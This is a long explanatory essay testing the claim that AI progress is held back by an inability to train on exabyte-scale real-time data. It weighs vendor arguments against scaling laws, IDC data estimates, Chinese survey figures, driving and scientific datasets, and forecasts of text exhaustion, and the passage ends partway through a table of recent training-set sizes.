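# Is training on exabyte-scale real-time data a bottleneck for AI progress?

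## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire their abilities by training for weeks or months on a very large body of text, code and images collected by a developer. The information in a released model mostly dates from before that collection ended. Phones, sensors, social platforms and scientific instruments produce hundreds of exabytes of new data a day, and almost none of it is used for training. Some engineers, researchers and companies conclude that models would improve faster if developers could train them on the world's data as it arrives. Whether they are right depends on what a model could learn from such data, what it would cost to process, and which training inputs are actually scarce.

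The data sizes in this argument span nine orders of magnitude. A terabyte (TB) is 10^12 bytes, and one byte stores about one letter of English. A petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes, an exabyte (EB) is a thousand petabytes, and a zettabyte (ZB) is a thousand exabytes.

### How a language model uses data

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the examples "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training begins, and the model then learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. In English, a token is about four bytes, or three quarters of a word, though Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, give a range of two to five bytes. They measure datasets in tokens because compression can change the storage size of the same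 material by orders of magnitude. An exabyte of plain English would be about 250 quadrillion tokens, but there is no fixed rate for converting video, such as doorbell-camera footage, into tokens.

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and training changes them gradually so that the model's predictions improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages. Pretraining comes first and gives the model its broad base of knowledge. It can involve trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to a score. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so no human has to score it. An epoch is one complete pass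 over the training data. If a developer runs several epochs, the model processes more tokens than the dataset contains, and only those in the first pass are fresh.

Developers normally prepare training data in batches. They collect, clean and store a dataset, which then stays fixed during the training run. A data stream arrives continuously, and a system processes each item as it comes. Learning from streams belongs to the field of continual learning, which *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines as the study of how agents learn from changing data rather than a fixed dataset.

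Training on a stream of data changes a model's parameters, whereas a chatbot that searches the news before it answers uses new text without changing them. Developers can keep a released model current without repeating pretraining. According to Bengio and colleagues, they do this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on smaller datasets, and by connecting it to databases of recent facts.

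### The claim and who makes it

The strongest form of the claim is that data from connected devices, social platforms and scientific repositories is growing very fast, but today's models train on only a small fraction of it. Since more data has made models better so far, the argument goes, the inability to train on the rest in real time must be slowing their progress.

Redpanda's *The convergence of AI and data streaming* (2026) estimates that the world generated 180 ZB of data in 2025, or about 490 EB a day. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Training tokens per parameter*, a table from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. At four bytes a token, that is 62 TB, or about one eight-millionth of the data generated in a day. The fraction is tiny, but it compares cleaned text with data of every kind.

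The fullest statement of the case is an article from Redpanda, which sells data-streaming software. It describes three "brick walls" ahead of AI. Public data is running out, training costs too much money and energy, and developers cannot train in real time because they still train every frontier model (the most capable models of the day) in batches. To get past the first wall, the article proposes using private data from factory sensors, banking systems, phones and doorbell cameras. The author says that the talk behind the article was not a "vendor pitch", but the article offers no experiment in which a model learned better from a stream than from a stored copy of the same data. The second wall is also hard to reconcile with the other two, because if training on today's datasets already costs too much, training on zettabytes would not solve that problem.

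Another streaming company, WarpStream, argues from an imaginary model named Leviathan, which trains for four months on tens of trillions of tokens with 300,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. Every hour in which the data pipeline fails to keep up wastes $600,000. At this scale, the company writes, "the limiting factor is no longer compute" but the systems that feed the chips. If Leviathan trained on 50 trillion tokens, however, that would be 200 TB of text, or about 19 megabytes a second over four months, which an ordinary laptop drive can supply. Raw web crawls, video and the monitoring data from the chips are much heavier loads than the tokens, so the pipeline may well need clever engineering to handle them.

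Other vendors make similar arguments. In Everpure's *AI Infrastructure and What Comes Next* (2026), a storage company's executive blames data, not compute, for stalling AI, cites a survey in which 86% of IT leaders said that storage was holding AI back, and introduces a product called Data Stream. The survey concerns businesses trying to use AI, not the training of frontier models. In *Why AI fails without real-time data*, Sinha, a product marketing manager at IBM, warns against models trained on "stale batch data", but the examples (fraud checks, shop prices, a car detecting a pedestrian) mostly concern data that a model receives while in use. VAST Data advertises learning on anything from live streams to exabyte-scale archives, and Confluent and DiffusionData's *Real-Time Data* recommend streaming as the answer to outdated AI. All these companies sell products meant to solve the problem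 they describe. They could still be right about the problem, but their claims need support from people who do not profit from them.

Some researchers make parts of this claim. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, argue that high-quality public text is nearly exhausted and that developers should turn to "edge" data, which phones, wearables and sensors generate and which usually stays on the device. They estimate smartphone data over five years at 33.1 EB, assuming about 1 GB per device. They praise this data as fresh and diverse, but concede that edge data can be noisy, unclean or harmful. They also name computing power as a second bottleneck, and propose using the phones' processors as well as their data. *An Intelligent Infrastructure as a Foundation for Modern Science* (2025) reports that most primary scientific data does not leave the laboratory promptly,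 and says that a system able to find and assess data at any moment would be immediately useful for AI training.

*A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (2017) starts from the same growth in data but reaches a different conclusion. It cites a forecast that connected devices would generate 400 ZB by 2018. That is more than twice Redpanda's figure for all data in 2025, which is a reason to treat such totals warily. The paper concludes that storing and processing all generated data would become impractical because hardware was improving more slowly than before. On that reasoning, growth in data makes processing power the scarce input.

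### Four meanings of "bottleneck"

The proponents do not all mean the same thing by the word, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Developers might have too little usable data. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that, if current trends continue, models will train on datasets about as large as the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Private messages and sensor logs add to the world's total data, but they are usable only if developers may lawfully train on them and they contain something a model hasn't already learned.

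Developers might instead have the data but lack the capacity to store and deliver it. Users of storage are the better source on this, and Meta (2026) reports that storage remains one of the main causes of GPU stalls, periods when chips sit idle waiting for data, because chips have improved faster than storage and networks. Meta also operates hundreds of exabyte-scale storage clusters, so a large company can store an exabyte. Data stalls waste computing time, so eliminating stalls that leave a cluster idle for a tenth of the day would give it 11% more computation.

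Lacking a method for learning from a stream would be a separate obstacle. Bengio and colleagues present a scenario in which progress slows by 2030 partly because developers fail to overcome the limits of continual learning. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who think that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge that can be gained from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit". TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) explains that Silver and Sutton propose giving agents a continuing stream of their own experience, whereas the language models they criticise carry little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. That stream would come from what the agent does and observes, so one can accept their whole argument and still doubt that exabytes of data from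 other people's phones would help.

That leaves compute, the supply of which is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But training on each token requires arithmetic, so data doesn't help a developer who lacks the compute to process it, however quickly the data arrives.

One way to separate these readings is to increase one input, hold the others fixed, and check whether capability rises. An input is the binding constraint if more of it would improve the model and more of the others would not. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) applies this kind of test by fixing the data and assuming unlimited compute. To test the claim about streams, a developer would get an exabyte of fresh data a day and keep the same chips and methods. If good text already keeps those chips busy,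 the new data can only replace some of it, and the model improves only if the new data is more useful per unit of compute than the text it replaces.

Shen and colleagues' proposal could not settle the question, because it adds the phones' data and processors together, and either might produce the gain. The historical record has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year and datasets about 2.5-fold, while algorithms have also improved. Models improved throughout, but the trend alone cannot show which input was responsible.

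### What a token costs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run takes. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Repeated tokens count each time they are used. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count.

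*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses this formula for pretraining and extends it to reinforcement learning, where the model learns from answers it generates and a reference copy evaluates them. Generation and evaluation each add a prediction pass of two operations per parameter for each generated token, which brings the total to about 10.

For example, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Six times the parameters times the tokens is 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the budget of 5.76 × 10^23. That budget was the same as for an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens.

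"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" examines how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Experiments with more than 400 models indicated that the two should grow in equal proportion, at an estimated 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one of 10 billion. Chinchilla, which was trained to test this finding with the same compute as Gopher, scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Gopher therefore had too few tokens for its size. This was a design choice rather than a shortage of text, since both models drew on the same collection.

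The 20-to-1 rule assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text, because every training run behind it ended before completing one epoch. The best ratio also varies between models. *On AI scaling*, a forum post, gives 37 as the best ratio for the largest Llama 3 model and suggests about 220 for a version that used only 1/32 of its network for each token.

Developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. By August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of tokens to active parameters in models with downloadable weights had been growing 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla figure. Among Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 had 400 tokens per active parameter, Kimi K2 had 484 and Qwen2.5-32B had 554. Mixtures of experts account for part of the rise. Much of the rest comes from overtraining, which means training a small model on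 more tokens than is optimal for the training budget because a small model is cheaper to run.

Shen and colleagues treat one overtrained model as proof of the power of data. Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, outperforms Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion. But by the formula, the two runs took nearly the same compute, 7.2 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the data were of equal quality, the 20-to-1 rule would predict that the larger model performs better, because its ratio of 29 tokens per parameter is much nearer the optimum than the smaller model's 1,875. Something besides the number of tokens therefore probably explains much of the smaller model's advantage, and better-chosen text is a likely candidate.

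Overtraining also hints at whether text is scarce. A developer short of text would put spare compute into a larger model or into repeated passes over the same text. Qwen2.5-32B was instead trained on 18 trillion tokens, when the rule gives about 650 billion for a model of its size, so a shortage at that size seems unlikely. The largest models have less room for overtraining. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on a similar number of tokens but had only 39 per parameter, close to the best ratio for a model of its kind.

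## Data from connected devices and scientific instruments

Machines generate most of the hundreds of exabytes of data a day that proponents of streaming cite. If the largest models are running short of good text, cameras, sensors and scientific instruments are a natural place to look for more data. Many of the published totals trace back to one market-research firm, IDC, which has estimated the world's yearly data output since 2007 and calls it the Global DataSphere.

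### How IDC arrives at its totals

*Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, by IDC's chief executive, Larini, puts the world's data output at 6.9 PB a second in 2025 and 17.1 PB a second in 2029. Both rates come from a forecast that IDC (2025) published in May 2025, so even the 2025 figure is a projection. They equal about 218 ZB and 539 ZB a year, or annual growth of about 25%. The 2025 rate amounts to 596 EB a day, whereas Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC* (2007) reported an IDC estimate of 161 EB for all of 2006.

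The DataSphere counts data that people and machines create, capture, replicate and consume, and including replication and consumption greatly inflates the total. When a million people stream the same 3 GB film, they add about 3 PB to a total of this kind but no new content. According to Larini's slides, only a tenth of the data is original. By that estimate, about 22 ZB a year, or 60 EB a day, does not duplicate other data in the total.

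*The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018) describes how the firm calculates the total. Its analysts estimate how many devices are in use in each of more than 70 categories, including medical scanners, surveillance cameras, petrol pumps and vending machines. They multiply each number by estimates of how much data such a device creates or captures, and of how much people copy and consume, then add up the results. Nobody measures the data itself, and the description gives no rates per device, so an outsider can't check whether the typical camera in the model records all day or only when something moves.

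The estimates depend heavily on assumptions about copying. The 2007 estimate assumed that people replicate each file three times on average, according to Redmond Channel Partner. A year later, *The Diverse and Exploding Digital Universe* (Gantz, Chute and colleagues, 2008) raised the total by 10%, partly because of a "better understanding of information replication".

IDC's forecasts have also changed considerably. It first forecast 35 ZB for 2020, then 44 ZB. Bennett notes in *Zettabytes of rubbish data* that IDC eventually reported 64.2 ZB. IDC attributed part of the excess to people working and entertaining themselves at home during the pandemic, but it had also revised some of its assumptions and calculations, as Digitalisation World's *Data storage crisis ahead?* reported. Its forecast for 2025 rose from 163 ZB to 175 ZB and is now equivalent to 218 ZB. Redpanda's figure of 180 ZB probably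 comes from an intermediate forecast, since 64.2 ZB growing at the 23% a year that IDC forecast in 2021 gives 181 ZB.

An error of a third in the estimated total hardly matters for AI training, because the usable part is several orders of magnitude smaller. The growth rate is more informative, and estimates of it agree fairly well: 27% a year in the 2018 forecast, 23% in the 2021 forecast and 25% now. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so developers are catching up with the world's data.

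### How much anyone keeps

People store very little of the world's data. IDC estimated that they kept less than 2% of the data from 2020 into 2021, according to Digitalisation World. The rest was only consumed, or was stored temporarily and then overwritten with newer data. The world had 6.7 ZB of storage capacity in 2020, and IDC expected this to grow by 19.2% a year, which would have brought it to about 16 ZB in 2025. Even if all of that storage had been empty on 1 January 2025, the year's data would have filled it before the end of the month.

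Storage companies have presented this gap as a shortage. Two of them, EMC and Seagate, sponsored the 2008 and 2018 IDC papers. Seagate expected about 13 ZB of the data from 2020 to be worth storing, and expected the world to lack room for at least 6 ZB of it.

David Rosenthal, a digital preservation specialist and the best-known critic of this reasoning, objects in DSHR's Blog (2016) that IDC estimates how much data is generated, while its readers treat the number as demand for storage. That demand depends on price, and when floods in Thailand nearly halved the supply of disk drives in 2011, prices almost doubled and buyers made do with less. Even stored data contains many copies. Apple sold 222 million iPhones in the year to October 2015, each with the same 8.5 GB operating system, and those copies took up 1.9 EB of newly made storage in total.

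In the blog's *Betteridge's Law Violation* (2018), Rosenthal adds that most data loses value quickly, and that owners keep it only when they expect its value to exceed the cost. On this account, the missing 6 ZB was data that nobody thought worth storing. This weakens the case for streaming but doesn't refute it, because an AI developer might have a use for data that its owner doesn't, such as the old camera footage a shop deletes. If so, we would expect developers to offer to pay for such data, and owners to start keeping it.

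The Chinese government surveys organisations about the data they produce and store, which provides a check on IDC's figures that doesn't depend on a firm selling forecasts. The National Data Resource Survey Working Group's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）* used about 14,400 valid responses for 2024, divided companies by size, and scaled the answers up to the whole country. Most of the companies were data-technology firms or firms that use a lot of data, so the national total depends heavily on the scaling. The report also counts copies and consumption, as IDC does, so its total of 41.06 ZB is comparable with IDC's but not more meaningful.

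Its storage figures are more useful. Chinese organisations and individuals added 1.15 ZB to storage in 2024, 2.8% of the data the country produced. But the total in storage rose by only about 0.36 ZB, to 2.09 ZB, which implies that they deleted or overwrote about 0.8 ZB that year. They used 62% of the stored data at least once during the year.

*2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026), a newspaper report on the next survey, gives figures for 2025, including data used for AI. China's data production rose to 52.26 ZB, which the surveyors put at 27.44% of the world's total, implying about 190 ZB worldwide. AI training and inference (running trained models) together used 199.48 EB. Inference used 101.34 EB of this, which leaves about 98 EB for training.

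| China, 2025 | Volume | Share of the year's production |
|---|---|---|
| Data produced | 52,260 EB | 100% |
| Net growth of stored data | 440 EB | 0.8% |
| Data used for AI training | 98 EB | 0.19% |
| High-quality datasets, total held | 0.9 EB | 0.0017% |

The 98 EB used for training must include far more than cleaned text, because it equals about 1.6 million copies of the text that Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. Video, behaviour logs for recommendation systems and repeated readings of the same files would all raise the total, so the figure alone does not show that training at exabyte scale is already ordinary. The inference figure also appears to include far more than text. Liu gives 21.1 quadrillion tokens for the year's use of models, which is 84 PB at four bytes each, less than a thousandth of the inference data. The datasets that the surveyors class as high-quality total 908 PB, just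 under 1% of the volume used for training.

### From a sensor to a training set

In an undated article on its forecast for 2019 to 2023, IDC projected that 55.9 billion connected devices would create 79.4 ZB of data in 2025, most of it video from surveillance cameras and similar equipment. In 2018 it had forecast over 90 ZB for 2025. IoT Analytics, another market-research firm, counted about 21 billion connected devices at the end of 2025, though it uses a narrower definition.

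The share for video also looks high. A camera running continuously at 4 megabits a second, a common rate for high-definition surveillance, produces about 16 TB a year. Half of 79.4 ZB would require 2.5 billion such cameras, but IHS Markit expected there to be about one billion surveillance cameras worldwide by the end of 2021. Cameras in cars, drones and homes narrow the difference, as would higher resolution.

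Data from China neither confirms nor rules out the forecast. Software and AI systems there generated 26.92 ZB in 2025, overtaking connected devices for the first time, according to Xinhua's *China's 2025 data production hits 52.26 zettabytes* (2026). Devices therefore produced less than 26.92 ZB, and if the rest of the world had the same mix, the global figure for devices would be below 98 ZB. The change in ranking matters more than the total, because over half of the data in the largest national survey now comes from programs, and much of it records what computers did.

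Most device data is discarded near where it is collected. A surveillance system typically overwrites its recordings after a few weeks, and an industrial controller may read a temperature a thousand times a second but report it once a minute. Sending all the data to a data centre would cost more than the owner expects to gain from it.

The device data that is kept is repetitive. If a camera records at a constant bitrate, an hour of video from an empty corridor takes up as much space as an hour from a busy kitchen, but a model can learn the corridor from a few frames. Most sensors monitor things that rarely change, because their owners installed them to catch exceptions. Bytes are therefore a poor measure of how much a model can learn from device data, since the informative part is small and takes work to find.

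Ownership further limits the data available for training. GMT8 Press' *National Data Resource Survey Report (2025) released* reports that companies accounted for about 90% of the growth in China's data in 2025. Companies circulated 1,935 EB of data, under 4% of national production, and only 11.65% of those sampled had bought any data. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given users of connected products a right to the data those products generate, and has required manufacturers to have a contract with the user before using non-personal data from them. A developer who wanted the readings from every factory would have to negotiate with very many owners, many of whom regard the readings as trade secrets.

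Missing labels are less of an obstacle than they used to be. A vibration reading is of little use for detecting faults unless someone has recorded whether the machine later broke, and few owners keep that record with the signal. But a model that predicts the next frame of a video needs no labels. In *GAIA-1*, Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023) trained such a model on driving video, with text and the car's movements as extra inputs. It learned to generate plausible traffic scenes from 4,700 hours of driving in London, which a modest fleet can record in a few weeks.

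### What car makers and robot builders select

Driving is the best-documented case of training on data from a fleet. DSHR's Blog (2020) quotes an estimate that an autonomous vehicle produces up to 30 TB in eight hours. At that rate, a million cars driving an hour a day would produce almost 4 EB daily, far more than any car maker collects.

In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, described how the company collected training data from customers' cars. Engineers trained a vision network on an initial dataset and installed it in the cars in "shadow mode", where it made predictions without controlling the car. They also wrote 221 triggers, which were rules for when a car should save a clip. One trigger fired when the camera and radar gave conflicting results for an object, and others when a detection flickered on and off or the driver braked unexpectedly. Tesla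 labelled the clips the cars sent back, corrected the network and repeated the process. After seven rounds, the dataset held a million ten-second clips from eight cameras, with six billion labelled objects, and took up 1.5 PB.

A million ten-second clips amount to about 2,800 hours of driving. Tesla had over a million cars on the road at the time, so if each drove for an hour a day, the whole dataset was equivalent to about 0.3% of one day's driving. The fleet was still valuable because it covered enough ordinary miles to find rare events, such as a truck shedding its load onto the motorway. But each car detected these events with a network that Tesla had already trained, and Tesla trained on the clips later, in batches, from a stored dataset.

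In *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020) at the chip maker Nvidia tested whether automatic selection of training data beats selection by experts. They ran several versions of a detector on about two million unlabelled frames from cars and selected about 19,000 frames, roughly 1%, on which the versions disagreed most. Experts chose an equal number by hand to improve detection at night. Training on the automatic selection improved the detection of pedestrians about three times as much as training on the experts' selection, and the detection of bicycles over four times as much.

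Robotics is a partial exception, because robots that handle objects have no equivalent of the web to learn from. The robotics company Generalist AI reported in *GEN-0* (2025) that its models improved predictably with more training data. It had 270,000 hours of data and was collecting another 10,000 a week. The company has an interest in this result, but it is what one would expect in a field where data limits progress. At the camera rate used above, 270,000 hours is about half a petabyte per camera. Even in robotics, the shortage is of recordings of someone performing a skilled task with the right equipment, which doorbell cameras don't supply.

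### Scientific instruments and their archives

Particle physicists discard nearly all the data from their largest experiments. In the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second inside each of the two largest detectors. One recorded crossing takes up about a megabyte, so keeping them all would produce about 40 TB a second, or 3.5 EB for each day of running. The detectors therefore use a two-stage filter called a trigger. Custom electronics first select about 100,000 crossings a second, taking no more than a few microseconds for each decision. Software then examines these more closely and saves between one thousand and several thousand a second, depending on the year and the detector. At a thousand a second, the trigger keeps one crossing in 40,000 and the rest are permanently lost.

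Physicists accept the loss because nearly all crossings show processes they understand. Some have worried that a filter designed around known theories could throw away something nobody predicted, and physicists at CMS, one of the two detectors, have added a neural network to the first stage to look for unusual crossings. They train it beforehand on a stored sample, and it then scores each crossing in about 50 nanoseconds. This strict time limit applies to using the network, not to training it. Much of the training data in this field comes from simulated collisions, because in a simulation physicists know which particles were really there.

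Survey telescopes keep their images but produce less data than their reputation suggests. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile records about 20 TB a night. Its raw images will total roughly 60 to 70 PB over the ten-year survey, equal to about ten seconds of IDC's DataSphere at the 2025 rate.

Genomics was expected to grow larger than either. *Big Data* (Stephens, Lee and colleagues, 2015) forecast that it would need 2 to 40 EB of storage a year by 2025, assuming that between 100 million and 2 billion human genomes had been sequenced by then. No one publishes a worldwide total, because hospitals and companies keep much of their sequence data private, but the largest public collections are far smaller than the forecast. *Logan* (Chikhi and colleagues, 2024) processed the entire Sequence Read Archive, the main public store, as it stood at the end of 2023. The archive contained about 50 petabases,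 or 50 quadrillion DNA letters. At two bits per letter, the sequence takes up 12.5 PB, and the accompanying quality scores bring the files to some tens of petabytes. These files were deposited over more than a decade, yet they total only a few percent of the lowest forecast for a single year. UK Biobank, one of the largest human sequencing projects, has sequenced about half a million genomes, or 0.5% of the 100 million assumed in the low forecast.

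Scientists have trained their most successful models on much less data than these archives hold. The table compares three of these models. Where file formats vary, data sizes are calculated from the number of values or letters.

| Model | Training data | Approximate size | Archive behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (protein structure) | Measured protein structures, plus its own predictions for about 350,000 sequences | 0.2 TB of structures | Protein Data Bank, about 170,000 structures |
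| Evo 2 (genomes) | 9.3 trillion DNA letters | 2.3 TB | Sequence Read Archive, 12.5 PB on the same basis |
| GraphCast (weather) | 39 years of global weather, every six hours | 54 TB | ERA5, several petabytes |

AlphaFold 2 had the smallest dataset and was arguably the greatest success. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) could draw on nearly every experimentally determined protein structure published up to their cut-off date, so in that sense they ran out of data. But more sequencing data would not have supplied the missing structures. The American organisation that maintains the archive of protein structures estimates that determining one costs around $100,000 on average, and decades of such work produced a dataset that fits on a laptop. The team partly made up for the shortage by having the model predict structures for new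 sequences and training it again on the confident predictions.

AlphaFold also uses raw sequences, and Jumper and colleagues measured how much having more of them helps. Before predicting a structure, the model looks up related proteins from other organisms, because positions that mutate together are often close together in the folded protein. Accuracy falls sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 relatives, while going beyond about 100 brings only small gains. A larger archive therefore helps by improving coverage of proteins that have few known relatives, and does almost nothing for the rest.

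*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) used about one letter of DNA for every 5,400 in the Sequence Read Archive, but this ratio exaggerates how much information was left out. A sequencing machine reads each stretch of DNA dozens of times to correct its errors, and thousands of laboratories sequence the same species. Assembling the overlapping reads into genomes therefore removes most of the archive's volume but little of its information.

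Weather forecasting is the strongest scientific case for training on fresh data, since the instruments report continuously and the climate is changing. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, trained GraphCast on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Each state of the atmosphere has 227 values at about a million points on the globe. The version trained on data up to 2017 outperformed the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures they tested. They also trained versions on data up to later years and tested them all on 2021, and the versions with more recent data made better forecasts. This benefit was on a scale of years, though, and the older version remained competitive. GraphCast needs current observations for every forecast, but it receives them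 as inputs and its parameters stay the same.

### Whether such data improves general models

The models in the table are specialised. GraphCast forecasts weather, and its success doesn't show that training on weather data would make a chatbot reason better. The claim about exabyte streams concerns AI progress in general, so it needs evidence of transfer, meaning that training on one kind of data improves performance on another.

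Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran the most direct test of whether training on one kind of data helps a model with another. They trained models with between 8 million and 30 billion parameters on seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech, images and the chemical formulas of molecules, first separately and then in pairs. Small models trained on two kinds usually did worse on each than models trained on the same amount of that kind alone, but this penalty shrank as the models grew. From the trend, they predicted that speech and text would begin to help each other at about 30 billion parameters. They then trained a model of that size on both, and it did better than models trained on either alone. This was a favourable case, because speech is recorded language and has much more in common with text than a factory's vibration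 readings do.

In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) continued training language models of several sizes on images, text and recordings from robots. A model that had also learned from general images and text planned robot tasks better than one trained on robot data alone. However, the added training weakened language skills in both the smallest and largest models. The smallest, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87% of its performance on text-generation tasks, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost only 4%.

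Transfer between similar machines works better. The Open X-Embodiment Collaboration (2023) pooled over a million recordings from 22 types of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than the method each laboratory had developed for its own robot.

These experiments don't rule out the proponents' view. Current models are much larger than the ones Aghajanyan and colleagues trained, and if competition between kinds of data keeps weakening as models grow, sensor data could eventually help with tasks unrelated to sensors. Video is the kind of device data most likely to help, because it shows how objects move and what people do with them, which text describes only in part. Platforms also already hold enormous quantities of video, with titles, speech and comments attached.

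## Text and video from the web and social platforms

Language models still get most of their knowledge from text, and the world's text is small enough to estimate. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text people have published and compared it with the amount that each new generation of models uses. People often cite their forecast when they say that AI is running out of data.

### How much text people have written online

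The team estimated the stock by multiplying three numbers:

tokens on the indexed web = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

The indexed web is the pages that search engines list. Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so the team estimated it from word frequencies. Suppose a word appears in one of every thousand documents in a large sample of the web. If Google reports 200 million results for it, the index probably holds about 200 billion pages. The team repeated this with 100 words, from common to rare, and the median estimate was 250 billion pages. Results varied widely between words, so the 95% interval runs from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

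They estimated the text per page from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, where the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At four bytes per token, the central estimates give a total of about 440 trillion tokens. The team's simulation, which samples each quantity from its range of uncertainty, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assume this stock grows by at most 10% a year. Google's index has hardly grown in a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear.

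At four bytes each, the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens come to about 2 PB, or one five-hundredth of an exabyte. At IDC's rate for 2025, the world generates that much data in 0.3 seconds. The code that controls a page's layout takes up 10 to 20 times as much space as the text, but even with that code the indexed web would occupy only 20 to 40 PB.

A second estimate is based on the number of internet users instead of the number of web pages. Using statistics from large platforms, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, including text on platforms that search engines can't reach. They scaled this amount to the number of internet users in each earlier year and added up the years, for a total of 3,100 trillion tokens, or about 12 PB.

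No exabyte-scale stream of text exists, because the yearly figure works out at only 2 to 5.5 TB of human writing a day. That is 23 to 63 megabytes a second, which a fast home internet connection could carry. A developer who received every word as people posted it would get less than a hundred-millionth of IDC's daily total.

### When one training run would use it all

Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or copies. Villalobos and colleagues conclude from other researchers' filtering experiments that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models noticeably worse. That leaves 51 trillion to 204 trillion tokens, or at most 0.8 PB. Developers can also train on the same text several times, with diminishing returns, and the team counts this as multiplying the stock by three to five. They estimate the resulting "effective stock" at around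 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Roughly 100 trillion of those 300 trillion tokens are fresh text, and the rest are repeats.

They projected demand in two ways. One extrapolates the past: across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. The other starts from computing power. If developers follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the formula for training compute can be rearranged to give the number of tokens a run needs:

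tokens = √(20/6 × training compute)

Data needs therefore grow with the square root of compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still reports fivefold yearly growth in compute, which means data needs rise 2.2-fold a year, close to the historical rate. The two projections diverge after about 2030, when the team expects limits on chips, electricity and money to slow the growth of compute. The team gave the two projections equal weight.

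In the median case, demand reaches the effective stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which corresponds to 408 trillion tokens under the formula. Overtraining would exhaust the stock sooner. If developers train on five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, they need √5, or 2.2, times as much data for the same compute, and would run out in 2027. At a hundred times the optimal ratio, they would have run out in 2025. The team attributes the popularity of overtraining to compute being "relatively scarce compared to data", so a shortage of compute is driving the practice that would exhaust the data soonest.

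In 2022, the same group forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2024. Two findings have since moved that date four years later. The first was that carefully filtered web text is as useful as books and scientific papers, which made the estimated stock of good text about five times larger. The second was that repeating text in training does little harm, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Both findings concern how existing text can be used, so the date evidently depends as much on technique as on supply, and another advance in technique could move it again.

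### What developers have trained on since the forecast

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted". The sizes of recent training sets offer a better test of whether text has run out, at least for the developers who publish them.

| Model | Released | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
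| OLMo 3 32B | November 2025 | 5.9 trillion |
| Trinity Large | November 2025 | 17 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | about 30 trillion, including Kimi K2's |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 30 trillion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | over 20 trillion |

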